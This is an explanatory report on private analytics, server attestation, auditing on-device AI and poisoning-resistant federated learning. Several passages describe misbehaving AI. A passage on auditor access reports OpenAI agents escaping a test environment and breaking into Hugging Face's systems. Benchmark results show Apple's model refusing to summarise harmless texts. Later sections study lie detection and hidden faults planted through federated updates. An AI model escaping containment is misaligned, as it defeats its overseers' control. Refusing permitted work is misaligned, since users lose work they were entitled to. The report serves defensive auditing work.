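This gives Apple realistic test material, which helps in auditing the model, but it is a poor way to find failures in use. A phone reports which invented email resembles Ben's, but not whether the summary of Ben's email was wrong. A harmful kind of prompt that only 50 people use stays below the threshold. If an email resembles nothing in the set, the phone still reports the closest message.

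Apple's account also omits ε and the number of participating phones, both of which are needed for the arithmetic above. A threshold of "hundreds of people" would be reasonable for 10 million phones at ε = 8, but also for other combinations. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well, and gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody can re-identify a person. In March 2025, NIST finalized its guidance on judging such promises, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues).

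### A language model that reads the transcripts

Google has taken a different approach, in which the text leaves the phone but only a sealed program can read it. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains the design. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its first use in Recorder, an app on Google's Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises speech. The developers wanted to know what people record, such as business meetings, reminders or notes to themselves.

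If Ben has turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting, his phone may encrypt a transcript and upload it with a policy attached. The policy lists the programs that may process the transcript and the privacy parameters they must use. Google's key service gives the decryption key only to those programs. Both the key service and the programs run in trusted execution environments. Before uploading the transcript, Ben's phone checks that the key service's software and the policy appear in a public transparency log.

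Inside the sealed environment, a small language model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, assigns each transcript to a topic. The program wipes the model's internal state before it loads the next transcript. Another step counts the topics and adds noise, and only the noisy counts leave the environment. Lagzdin and Ramage show a chart of topics that Google produced this way at ε = 1.

The policy fixes the noise but lets developers change the question they put to the model. They can change it often, because the noise protects the counts whatever the model looks for. Even a question designed to single out one user would fail to do so. Developers can ask new questions without new software on the phones, which loosens the restriction that hampers ENPA. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest asking whether the user is frustrated, or having a second model in the sealed environment grade the summaries that the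 phone's own model wrote.

This kind of grading could answer the question about the two medicines. A model in the sealed environment could read conversations with an on-device assistant and count those in which the assistant gave dangerous advice. With central noise at ε = 1, a count of even 100 such cases among 10 million conversations would be clearly larger than the noise.

The grader's mistakes would be a bigger obstacle. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, it would add 1,000 false cases to the 100 real ones. The developers could estimate that error rate on invented conversations, but they could not open the flagged ones to check. In its accounts of the system, Google uses topics as examples and reports no failures that the system has uncovered, so finding failures this way is a reasonable hope but unproven.

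### What Google's guarantee covers

Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee in Recorder as "user-level". Cheu and colleagues say more exactly that the system treats each upload as a separate unit. If Ben's phone uploads one transcript a week, ε = 1 covers his week, but if it uploads seven, the combined ε could reach 7. Developers who want a guarantee per user have to schedule uploads accordingly. Cheu and colleagues plan to let the system group uploads by user and period instead.

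They also show why every intermediate step needs noise. Before counting anything, the system limits how many categories one upload may contribute to. It sets this limit at the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per upload in a sample. Suppose an attacker who controls the server wants to know whether Alice's upload falls into one category, "normal", or two, "normal" and "embarrassing". The attacker surrounds her upload with 82 fake ones that fall into one category and 17 that fall into two. The 83rd-lowest of the 100 values then equals Alice's, so an exact percentile would reveal how many categories her upload falls into. The system uses a noisy percentile to prevent this.

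Noise protects Alice from fake uploads but not from leaks in the hardware. An operator might infer something from the length of an encrypted file, how long a program runs, or how it accesses memory. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not yet prevent such leaks. They also assume that the chip's manufacturer is not colluding with Google. Uploads have an expiry date, but outsiders can't verify that Google enforces it.

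Someone who broke into Google's sealed environment could read transcripts of people's conversations, whereas ENPA's two servers would have obtained only rows of zeros and ones if they had colluded. In return for the greater risk, Google gets answers to questions that nobody had thought of when the phone's software shipped.

Google's newest system reduces that risk by going back to computing sums. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, accept that researchers will keep finding leaks in trusted execution environments. In their design, each phone encrypts its contribution so that the server can add up contributions without decrypting them. Small committees of phones hold the hints needed to decrypt the noisy total. Individual data never appears in readable form on the server, even inside the trusted execution environment. Each contributing phone sends a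 single message, whereas Google's earlier cryptographic systems needed phones to stay online through several rounds.

Google is introducing this for SafetyCore, the Android component that supports on-device warnings about unwanted content. Gascón and Raykova hope to learn which threats SafetyCore's classifiers catch and to adjust the classifiers' thresholds, much as health authorities wanted to do with contact-tracing apps. But the phone can't count threats that the classifier misses, just as it couldn't count warnings that the NHS app failed to send.

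### A shared protocol, still in draft

Apple and Google can build systems like these because they control the phones and can afford to hire cryptographers. A small company that ships a model inside its own app needs a ready-made system and an independent organisation to run the second server. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on a common protocol since 2022.

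*Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) generalises the arrangement that ENPA used. Phones split their measurements between two servers, which check and add them, and neither server sees a measurement as long as at least one is honest. The protocol, DAP, can work with Prio, Poplar or other methods with the same structure. Because every program would follow one specification, developers could test their software against a reference version. Geoghegan expects this to catch many of the faults that were hard to find in ENPA.

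DAP is not yet a standard. The working group had planned to submit it for approval in December 2023. The group began its final review, called a last call, in September 2025, but on 1 December the group's chair, Benjamin Schwartz, asked for a revised draft. According to the draft's document history (Geoghegan and colleagues), reviewers' comments needed answers, and the specification of the underlying cryptography (Barnes and colleagues) had not reached its own last call.

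In *draft-ietf-ppm-dap-18 update*, Geoghegan (2026) told the group in May that the editors hoped to restart or continue the last call after the next version. Two more versions followed, and the twentieth draft appeared in October 2026. The IETF still lists it as needing revision and waiting for the cryptographic specification. The latest versions changed the message format, so a phone and a server that follow different drafts may be unable to exchange reports.

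## How can outsiders check what on-device AI and its servers do?

Private telemetry protects people only if phones and servers run the software that their makers describe. An auditor can take a phone apart, but some phones send their harder requests to servers in buildings the auditor doesn't control. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the server system behind the more demanding features of Apple Intelligence, so that outsiders could check its servers too.

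### A request to Private Cloud Compute

A large model has to read a request to answer it, so Apple could not use end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages unreadable to the server. Apple's technical overview, *Private Cloud Compute*, sets five requirements instead. The server may use personal data only to answer the request and must keep none of it afterwards. Technical means must enforce this, because a policy could change. Apple's own staff must have no way to access the server, even during an outage, and an attacker must not be able to single out one user's requests. Researchers must be able to verify all this and confirm that the servers run the software they inspected.

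Suppose Ben asks his iPhone whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the phone's software routes the question to PCC. Before sending anything, the phone obtains a list of available servers and checks each one. A PCC server's hardware produces a hash of the software it has started, called a measurement. Changing one character of the code would change the measurement. The server sends the measurement to the phone, signed with a key that nobody can copy out of the server's security chip.

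The phone then checks that a certificate shows Apple approved this particular machine and that the measurement matches a release in PCC's transparency log. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the question so that only servers that passed can read it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address from Apple. The request also carries a single-use token that shows the device is allowed to use the service but doesn't identify its owner. The server deletes the question after answering it and has no general-purpose log in which a copy could remain.

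Attestation without the log would leave a loophole. Apple signs all of PCC's software, so it could sign a special version that copies requests and load it onto a few servers. The log makes this hard to do in secret, because phones reject software that is not in it and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. In a simple log, the operator publishes a fingerprint after each release:

fingerprint₃ = H(fingerprint₂, release 3)

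Each fingerprint depends on every earlier release, so anyone who kept an old fingerprint can detect a later change to the history. Real logs usually arrange the hashes in a tree, which makes checking faster. Apple could still log the special version, but researchers could then find it. Google also pairs attestation with a public log for the analytics in its Recorder app, and it uses trusted hardware to train models.

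Apple promises to publish each release of its server software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates come out first. Until then, Ben's phone may trust software that no outsider has seen. Researchers then get the program files, part of the security-critical source code and a virtual research environment that runs the server software on a Mac. Apple pays rewards for the flaws they find.

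### The extension to Google Cloud

At first Apple made PCC's chips and operating system and ran the data centres. In June 2026 it announced that its most demanding AI tasks would run on Google Cloud, using models Apple had built with technology from Google's Gemini. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the hardware as NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors with a built-in trusted execution environment, and Google's Titan security chip.

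Ben now has to trust more companies, but Apple has tried to limit how much he must trust any one of them. Attestation must rest on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak data if someone subverted it. An append-only ledger records all the Google hardware in the system. Apple still approves all the software, and iPhones will refuse anything else. Apple and Google also built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

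Apple described the summer of 2026 as a preview during which the system would gradually reach its full set of protections. InfoQ (2026) noted in July that the updated security guide and research documentation would follow later in the year, and that Apple had not disclosed which Google regions it was using. The first users therefore sent their data before outsiders could properly check the new system. Apple did warn them with a prompt that asks permission before a feature sends data to Google Cloud, as MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) reported.

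### What attestation leaves open

Attested code can still be faulty. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) disclosed a serious flaw in PCC's published software that could have undermined its privacy guarantees. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, found the flaw with Apple's research environment and received $150,000. A server running the flawed release would have passed every check on Ben's phone, because the release's measurement was in the log. But Selmanaj could find the flaw only because Apple had published the software, which counts in favour of the design.

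Published software can still be hard to read. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, the first independent study of how Apple devices use the system, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) note that Apple releases only part of the source code and that its builds are not reproducible, meaning that an outsider can't compile the source and get the same file that Apple ships. They had to reconstruct much of the phone's side of the system from machine code. The phone's side used the published protocol, but the live service skipped one check described in Apple's documentation and another that appears in the source code. Neither gap let a stranger read users' requests, but the second shows that a service can behave differently from its published source, perhaps because of a setting.

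The same study found that PCC's answers did not depend on earlier questions. This test would probably detect a server that used Ben's earlier questions in its answers, but not one that stored them without using them. The result therefore doesn't confirm the study's conclusion that the servers keep no user data. The evidence that PCC doesn't store questions comes from reading its software.

Servers can also leak data through their hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 that extract secrets from a trusted execution environment. In both, someone with access to a machine fits a device between its memory modules and their sockets. The attacks exploit a weakness in how current processors encrypt memory, which only a hardware change can fix. They are harder to carry out in a guarded data centre. Apple says it does not depend on such processor features alone, and it also limits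 the data one compromised server could expose. Only a small group of servers can read each request, and the equipment that picks the group doesn't receive the sender's identity.

Measuring software cannot rule out tampering with the machine, so Apple commissioned Ernst & Young to examine how it prepares PCC servers for service. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers this preparation for the year to April 2026, but not the AI's behaviour.

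Finally, none of these checks shows whether the answer about the medicines was right. Dittmar and colleagues tested PCC on thousands of benchmark questions between December 2025 and March 2026, before the Gemini-based models arrived. When the model failed to give one clear answer to a biology or health question, it tended to give several. If Ben gets a dangerous answer, Apple can't look it up because the server has deleted it, so this kind of failure has to be found through tests.

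### An audit of what companies document

An auditor of on-device AI first has to decide what to examine. Chung and Badhe (2026) argue in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that examining the model alone is not enough. An assistant that runs entirely on Ben's phone can still combine his calendar with his email, infer that he is ill, store that inference and include it in a message to his employer.

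Auditors therefore examine a "feature boundary", which is one capability, such as preparing for a meeting, together with the data it can draw on, what it stores, the tools and servers it can call, and the updates that can change it. They also have to record what lies just outside the boundary. If the assistant hands a draft to a mail app, a good result for the assistant doesn't cover the mail app, and the auditor can't grade the whole workflow until someone has examined both.

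Each feature gets a level from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions. Level 0 requires positive evidence that a control is missing. Level 1 means the control is general, such as a broad permission. Level 2 requires a control designed for the feature, and level 3 requires one that the maker enforces and has tested. If the documents leave an important point unsettled, the result is "undetermined".

Evidence is graded separately. A policy statement is E1, and a design description or a setting that outsiders can inspect is E2. E3 requires a record of something that happened, such as a test log or a completed evaluation. E4 is a full validation, which includes trying to make the control fail and repeating the validation after each important change. Level 3 requires E4 evidence, so a company can't reach it by publishing a better description.

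Chung and Badhe applied the method to four features. Foundation Models is the interface apps use to access Apple's on-device model, and Chung and Badhe assessed the text-only version from 2025. AICore is the Android component that runs Gemini Nano. Recall is a Windows feature that takes snapshots of the screen and makes them searchable.

| | Foundation Models | PCC | AICore and Gemini Nano | Recall |
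|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the data the feature can reach | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limits on mixing contexts and drawing inferences | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory and deletion | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Control and notice when data goes to tools or servers | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Accountability, user recourse and review of changes | Undetermined | 1 | Undetermined | 1 |

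Chung and Badhe acknowledge that the scores leave out a good deal. PCC and Recall both score 2 for memory, but PCC's documents specify that it keeps nothing, whereas Recall's specify what it keeps and for how long. Nearly all the evidence was E2. The only E3 evidence was the Ernst & Young examination, which counted only for the preparation of servers.

The fourth row is the most informative because a regulator can use it to decide what to ask for. A company could publish a specification of when a notice appears, who sees it, where the data is going and what it contains, then supply a log from a real run. An outside test has already provided part of this information for Apple. Dittmar and colleagues found that the device chose between its local model and PCC without telling the user, and that no setting kept everything local. On macOS 15.4, summarising an email on request used PCC, but the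 automatic preview in the inbox did not. The prompt for Google Cloud came after this test.

Chung and Badhe also specify tests, though they ran none. In one, the auditor puts a distinctive code word in an invented user's personal mail, asks the assistant to prepare for a meeting using only work files, and looks for the word in the result. Finding the word once proves a leak, but a dozen clean runs prove much less unless the auditor knows that the assistant had a chance to reach the personal mail and can repeat the test after updates.

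For organisations that manage many devices, they propose a minimal event record with four groups of fields:

- the feature, region, policy, type of task and test, so that an analyst compares like with like
- the software build
- the event, such as a transfer of data or a notice to the user, with a code in place of the recipient's name
- whether the device reported the event, failed to report it or was not collecting it

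The record leaves out messages, screenshots and inferred facts. An analyst could compare two successive builds, list the recipients that appear only in the newer one, and check whether users were notified and whether anyone had reviewed the change. A device that reports nothing counts as missing data, not as safe. The codes change from one comparison period to the next, and reports leave out very small groups of devices. Even so, collecting the record moves from auditing towards monitoring, because the data comes from devices in use. Nobody has collected such events yet, so it is unknown how well the method would catch problems.

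The study uses only public documents. A company may have controls that it never described, or describe controls that don't work. Both authors work for Google, one of the companies they assessed, and so did the colleague who repeated the scoring as a check. The two sets of scores agreed on 19 of 20 points. They differed on accountability for Google's AICore, which one author scored 1 and the colleague marked "undetermined". The final table uses the stricter result. The study leaves out Google's Private AI Compute, the closest equivalent to PCC, so it's a poor basis for comparing the companies.

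### False headlines on the lock screen

In December 2024 an iPhone alert under the BBC's name falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. Apple Intelligence had condensed several BBC notifications into one line and got one of them wrong. In November the same feature had turned a New York Times story about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested". As Willison (2024) understood it, a model with 3 billion parameters wrote these summaries on the phone.

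A newsroom can't see a summary generated on a reader's phone, so the errors became known through screenshots. The BBC could not independently verify the screenshot of the New York Times alert. Users could report a bad summary to Apple, but Apple did not say how many did.

Apple declined to comment at first. In January 2025 it promised an update to make clear that AI had written the summaries, which critics called inadequate. After another error, involving Washington Post content, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining ones in italics, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Heise's *AI summaries reactivated* reported that news summaries returned in a test version of iOS 26, with results ranging from funny to confusing.

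The suspension dealt only with errors that a publisher could complain about. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* pointed out that summaries of personal and work messages continued. A wrong summary of a text from Ben's sister would have reached only his phone. When he opened the message, he would probably have noticed the mistake and thought no more about it.

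### Testing a local model

Apple opened its on-device model to app developers (Apple, 2025), which gave outsiders a better method than collecting screenshots. Anyone with a recent iPhone or Mac can write a small app and put thousands of questions to the model, using only electricity and time. Apple does not see the questions, so it can't block a tester, charge by the question, or recognise an auditor's account and treat it differently, as the provider of a hosted model could. PCC is closer to a hosted model in this respect. Dittmar and colleagues hit a limit of about 1,000 requests a day on PCC, and sometimes a longer suspension, so they needed several devices to finish their benchmarks.

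The nonprofit AI Forensics built such an app to look for bias in summaries. It wrote 200 fictional news stories, made four versions of each that differed in the protagonist's ethnicity, and had the model summarise every version ten times. The summaries mentioned the protagonist's ethnicity 53% of the time for white protagonists, 64% for Black, 86% for Hispanic and 89% for Asian protagonists, according to The Decoder.

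A second test used more than 70,000 short texts, each about two people in different jobs, with a pronoun that could refer to either. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports that Apple's model assigned the pronoun to one of them in 77% of its summaries, and 67% of those assignments followed gender stereotypes. Random guessing would match the stereotype about half the time, so the model is biased, though not consistently. In 900 other ambiguous scenarios, it invented a connection 15% of the time, such as stating which of two clients had tested positive for a disease. Google's Gemma3-1B, a third of the size, did so 6% of the time, so small size alone doesn't explain the Apple model's error rate.

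AI Forensics wrote its texts to be ambiguous, which AppleInsider considers the study's biggest flaw because real messages may seldom be so unclear. The percentages are therefore limited evidence about daily use. But the ambiguity doesn't explain the difference from Gemma's results, because Gemma received identical texts.

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the reliability of the same developer interface in August 2026. They asked it 110 questions based on false premises, such as questions about things that do not exist. A good model would object to these questions or decline to answer. They also asked it to summarise 310 harmless texts, and gave the same questions and texts to three open-weight models of similar size.

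| | Apple | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented an answer to a false-premise question | 69% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Refused to summarise a harmless text | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Summaries faithful to the text | 86% | 81% | 74% | 68% |

Apple's model was the best at summarization, the task Apple mainly built it for, at least when it didn't refuse. Another language model judged whether the summaries were faithful, and no human checked its judgments. The false-premise result is more worrying because Apple's model gave about 99% confidence for nearly all its answers, whether they were right or wrong.

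Pandey and colleagues then asked whether a user could tell right answers from wrong ones. They took 3,019 confident short answers, 2,161 of them wrong, and trained a classifier on 15 visible features such as length, hedging and stated confidence. Its AUC was 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. Oversight that relies on complaints will therefore catch only errors that users can check against something else. The Mangione headline contradicted the news, but an invented fact about a medicine might not contradict anything Ben knows.

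An app developer can reduce the problem without Apple's help by asking the model the same question several times and withholding the answer when the replies disagree. In one test, this cut the rate of confidently made-up answers from 75% to 3% and raised the share of correct answers among those still given from 43% to 83%. The method takes several times the computation and leaves more questions unanswered.

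Both studies' results apply directly to other companies' apps that use the interface, but only indirectly to Apple's notification summaries, which produced the false headlines. Apple generates those summaries with a specially trained version of the model that it doesn't open to developers, and neither study tested that version.

Results also go out of date quickly and may not apply to other phones. In *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly between iPhone 16 and iPhone 17 Pro*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer ran the same 50 cases on two phones with the same test version of iOS 27. The iPhone 17 Pro Max completed 49 and the iPhone 16 completed 30. An Apple employee confirmed that the two phones run different models, one with 20 billion parameters and the other with 3 billion. AI Forensics had tested an earlier model than either. Auditors reporting on "Apple's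 on-device model" therefore need to name the phone and the software version.

Models inside other companies' apps usually have no public interface, so researchers have to extract them. West, Thiemann and colleagues (2024) did this for the vision models in Instagram and TikTok in *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels*. They worked out how each app prepared an image for its model, rebuilt the process and ran their own test images through it. TikTok's model estimated age and gender, less accurately for minors and Black people. Instagram's model was built to detect more than 500 visual concepts, and its accuracy varied with the demographic group of the person pictured. Both apps could draw these conclusions without sending the images off the phone, and users would have had no way of noticing.

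### Proving that a model took a test

Anyone who doubts a test result for an open-weight model can rerun the test. With a closed model, the developer wants to keep the parameters secret, and the auditor may want to keep the test questions secret so that the developer can't train on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the two sides put the parameters and the questions into a trusted execution environment.

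The environment starts from published software and attests to it. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, then upload the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The environment decrypts both, computes their hashes, runs the test and releases only the total score. It also posts a signed statement to a transparency log:

hash of the model, hash of the test → score

When a user later sends a question to a server that supports the scheme, the server can return a proof that the model answering it has the same hash as the model that was tested. The proof also covers the question and the answer. If the answer about the medicines did harm, Ben could show a court or regulator which model gave it and how that model scored on the test.

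Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's servers. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word) cost $5.80 in the sealed environment, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics card. The sealed version cost about 48 times as much as a graphics card, the usual way to run such a model, mostly because Amazon's sealed environment could not use one. The researchers expect newer hardware to bring the overhead down to about five times.

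The log entry proves that a stated model got a stated score on a stated test, but the test may be a bad one. If its questions are secret, the public has to rely on the auditor and the regulator to have chosen well. The scheme also lets a developer test a compressed model and offer the result as evidence about the full one. It can prove that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 51% on a general knowledge test, while the full model scored 59%.

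Everyone also has to trust the maker of the hardware. Running the audit on several makers' hardware would make a false score harder to produce, but it would also create more places where the secrets could leak. For an open-weight model on a laptop, the user can identify the model without any of this by comparing the file's hash with the one in the log. Identifying a closed model on a phone would require the platform owner's help, since the phone itself would have to attest to which model it was running.

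### How much access an auditor needs

Companies resist giving auditors access to a model's internal workings, and auditors usually ask for more. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure how much this access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their level of access to the model, the number of queries they could make, and the amount of computation they could use. The lowest level of access was the model's output alone. Higher levels added the raw scores behind the output, then the model's internal layers one at a time, starting with the layer closest to the output.

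How much deeper access to a model helped auditors depended on the task. More questions and computation helped more than deeper access did in estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. Detecting whether a developer had swapped in the model's response to a different question depended heavily on access, and access to the layers nearest the input helped most. For detecting lies by large language models, the first step of access to the internal layers brought most of the benefit, and deeper access sometimes made results worse for kinds of lies the auditor had not trained on.

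The first two experiments used small models trained on artificial data, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for a system like Gemini Nano. But the result for group differences fits what AI Forensics achieved using only outputs and a very large number of texts. A closed model on a phone suits this kind of audit well. Swapping responses is also harder there, because the developer would have to build the swap into software that runs on the auditor's own device. Finding lies is harder too, because Apple's interface does not reveal the model's internal probabilities or its layers, while an open-weight model gives an auditor both.

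Auditors of hosted systems often get far less access, and their legal rights to more are incomplete and inconsistent. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation conducted after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers carried it out over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue seven questions agreed in advance, OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they were not allowed to question the main model involved.

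## Can a federated model be audited when no one sees the training data?

An auditor can test a finished model, but only on inputs that somebody thinks to try. To learn why a model fails, or whether someone tampered with it, auditors normally also examine its training data. Federated learning is designed to prevent this. The participants also can't see how the organiser combines the model updates they send.

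Phone keyboards are the usual example. A model that suggests the next word learns best from what people really type, which includes passwords and private messages.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the standard method, federated averaging. In each round, the server picks a random group of phones and sends them the current model. Each phone trains the model on its own data, often in several passes, and returns the result. The server then averages the results, giving more weight to phones with more data:

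new model = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

Here w₁ stands for the parameters the first phone returns, n₁ for the number of examples it trained on, K for the number of phones in the round, and n for the total number of examples.

Suppose one parameter starts at 20. Ana's phone has 100 examples and returns 24, Ben's has 300 and returns 27, and Carla's has 100 and returns 22. The new value is (100 × 24 + 300 × 27 + 100 × 22) / 500 = 25.4. The server does the same for every other parameter and starts the next round with a new group of phones.

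Averaging works because all the phones start from the same model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters, the result was much worse than either model. When the two models had started from the same parameters, the average was better than both.

Phones upload slowly and usually take part in training only while charging on unmetered Wi-Fi. Having each phone train for more steps before sending an update cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with sending an update after every step.

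### How masks hide an update

In this basic version, the server can subtract the old model from what each phone returns to get the phone's update, the change that the owner's data caused. McMahan and colleagues note that for one simple kind of language model, the update reveals exactly which words the owner typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, warn that a neural network's update can also reveal individual words. To prevent this, they designed a form of secure aggregation that needs only one server.

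In the example, the three updates are 4, 7 and 2. We ignore the weights to keep the numbers small, so the server needs only the sum. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number: 31 for Ana and Ben, 58 for Ana and Carla, and 12 for Ben and Carla. In each pair, one phone adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it. The sums are modulo 100, so Ben's result, 7 − 31 + 12 = −12, becomes 88.

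| Phone | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 4 | + 31 + 58 | 93 |
| Ben's | 7 | − 31 + 12 | 88 |
| Carla's | 2 | − 58 − 12 | 32 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 13 | 0 | 13 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. The server can compute the total, 13, but not any of the three updates. In practice the phones can't contact each other directly, so they exchange keys through the server without revealing the resulting secrets to it. Each pair then expands its short secret into a mask for each of the model's parameters, which may number in the millions.

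Phones often drop out halfway through. If Carla's battery dies before her phone replies, the server gets 93 + 88, which is 81 modulo 100, instead of the correct sum of 11. The extra 70 comes from the masks that Carla's phone should have cancelled. To prepare for this, each phone splits the key to its masks into shares and gives them to the other phones at the start. If enough phones remain, they can send the server their shares of Carla's key, and the server can rebuild her masks and remove them.

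If Carla's reply is only late, a server that has already rebuilt her masks could read it when it arrives. Each phone therefore adds another mask that it shares with no partner. The other phones help the server remove this private mask if the phone replied, or the paired masks if it didn't, but never both.

One of the designers wrote in *pseudo-homomorphic encryption*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, that most of the work went into reducing communication and handling devices that fail to finish. With 1,024 phones and about a million parameters, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) still applies similar masks and recovery to recordings of brain activity.

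### What the masks hide from an auditor

The masks hide Ben's 7 whether it is an honest result, the product of a corrupted file, or a deliberate attempt to spoil the model, known as poisoning. If an attacker tries to make the model work badly for everyone, the organiser will eventually notice because accuracy stops improving. An attacker who tries to change the model's behaviour on only a few chosen inputs is harder to notice. The finished model will pass ordinary tests, since an auditor has no reason to try those inputs.

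An organiser that can see the updates can compare them and discard any that look strange. *ByzSFL* (2025) points out that encryption complicates even simple checks, such as measuring an update's size.

Discarding unusual updates also harms some users when nobody is attacking. A person who types in a minority dialect will produce unusual updates, and a filter that removes them makes the keyboard worse for people who already get poor suggestions. An organiser may not notice this, because those people have little effect on average performance.

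### Limits on the size of an update

A size limit is the easiest check to combine with secrecy. The organiser sets a bound B and requires every update u to satisfy

√(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²) ≤ B

where u₁ to u_d are the changes to the model's d parameters. Honest phones shrink their updates to fit.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) tested how much it helps to limit the size of each participant's update, using models that recognised handwritten digits and small photographs. Each round had 30 or 40 participants. Without a limit, one malicious participant could plant a hidden fault in a single round by sending an update large enough to outweigh the others. A limit prevented this. It also stopped an attacker who took part in every round, as long as the attack targeted common inputs, and it barely reduced accuracy.

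A limit protected rare inputs, such as a 7 written in the European style, much less well. Few honest participants have examples of them, so few honest updates counteract malicious ones. The model has to learn rare examples to serve people whose handwriting or language is unusual, so training it to ignore them would not be a good solution.

Under secure aggregation the server can't measure an update, so the phone has to prove that its update is within the limit. In RoFL, the phone sends a commitment, which fixes the update without revealing it, and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed update is within the limit and reveals nothing else about it.

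Proofs of this kind have become more practical. RoFL has to abandon a round if it detects cheating, so one malicious phone could hold up training. ACORN-robust can finish the round, but with 1,000 phones it needs 9 to 13 exchanges of messages, and each exchange means waiting for slow phones. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to three exchanges but requires about 1.6 times as much computation on each phone. Its privacy proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, and its tests allowed for at most 5% of phones being malicious and 5% dropping out.

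Even then, a malicious phone can still send false numbers within the permitted range. The proof limits how much harm the phone can do in one round, but doesn't show that it trained on real data.

### Testing the model on devices

An organiser can check the resulting model on real data instead of checking each contribution. Phones can run a candidate model in the background on text their owners have typed and return only the model's scores, which secure aggregation can combine. Alternatively, the organiser can give the new model to some users and see how well it works for them.

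*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google tested a model for its Android keyboard, Gboard, in an experiment with 3.5 million devices in each group. Google measured how fast people typed and how often they changed the keyboard's suggestions. Nobody had to read what they typed, but this kind of test still involves monitoring how people use the keyboard, and it exposes them to a model that may be faulty.

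A test of this size would reveal a model that was slightly worse for everybody, but it could easily miss a fault that affected few people. Suppose a new model halved the typing speed of one user in 10,000. That would be 350 people in a group of 3.5 million, and the group's average speed would fall by only 0.005%. To find such a fault, Google would have to know which users to look at separately.

### An outside auditor with its own data

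*FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending the updates to an independent organisation that has some suitable training data of its own. In each round, this auditor trains the current model on its reference data and uses the resulting update as a standard for judging the others.

The auditor picks out the 30% of parameters in each device's update that are largest or furthest from what other devices sent. It then compares their direction with that of its own update:

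trust score = max(0, cos(selected part of the device's update, auditor's update))

The cosine is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they oppose each other. An update whose cosine with the auditor's update is negative gets a trust score of zero. The auditor also rescales every update to the length of the auditor's own update, so that nobody gains influence by sending a large one. The server then averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

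Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 devices, 20 of which took part in each of 500 rounds. They gave the devices photographs from standard collections and tested three kinds of attack by malicious devices. The figures below are for photographs in ten categories, spread evenly over the devices, and an attack in which malicious devices reversed part of their updates.

| Share of devices that were malicious | Accuracy with plain averaging | Accuracy with the auditor |
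|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 85.8% |
| 50% | 54.2% | 73.9% |
| 60% | 47.1% | 71.2% |
| 70% | 19.7% | 66.7% |

The result for 70% is impressive because methods that compare devices only with one another fail once most of them are malicious. Both columns use the same improved training on the devices, so the gap between them comes from the auditor's scoring and rescaling. A round with the auditor took 7.5 minutes, compared with 4.1 for ordinary federated averaging, mostly because the server had to send the auditor every update.

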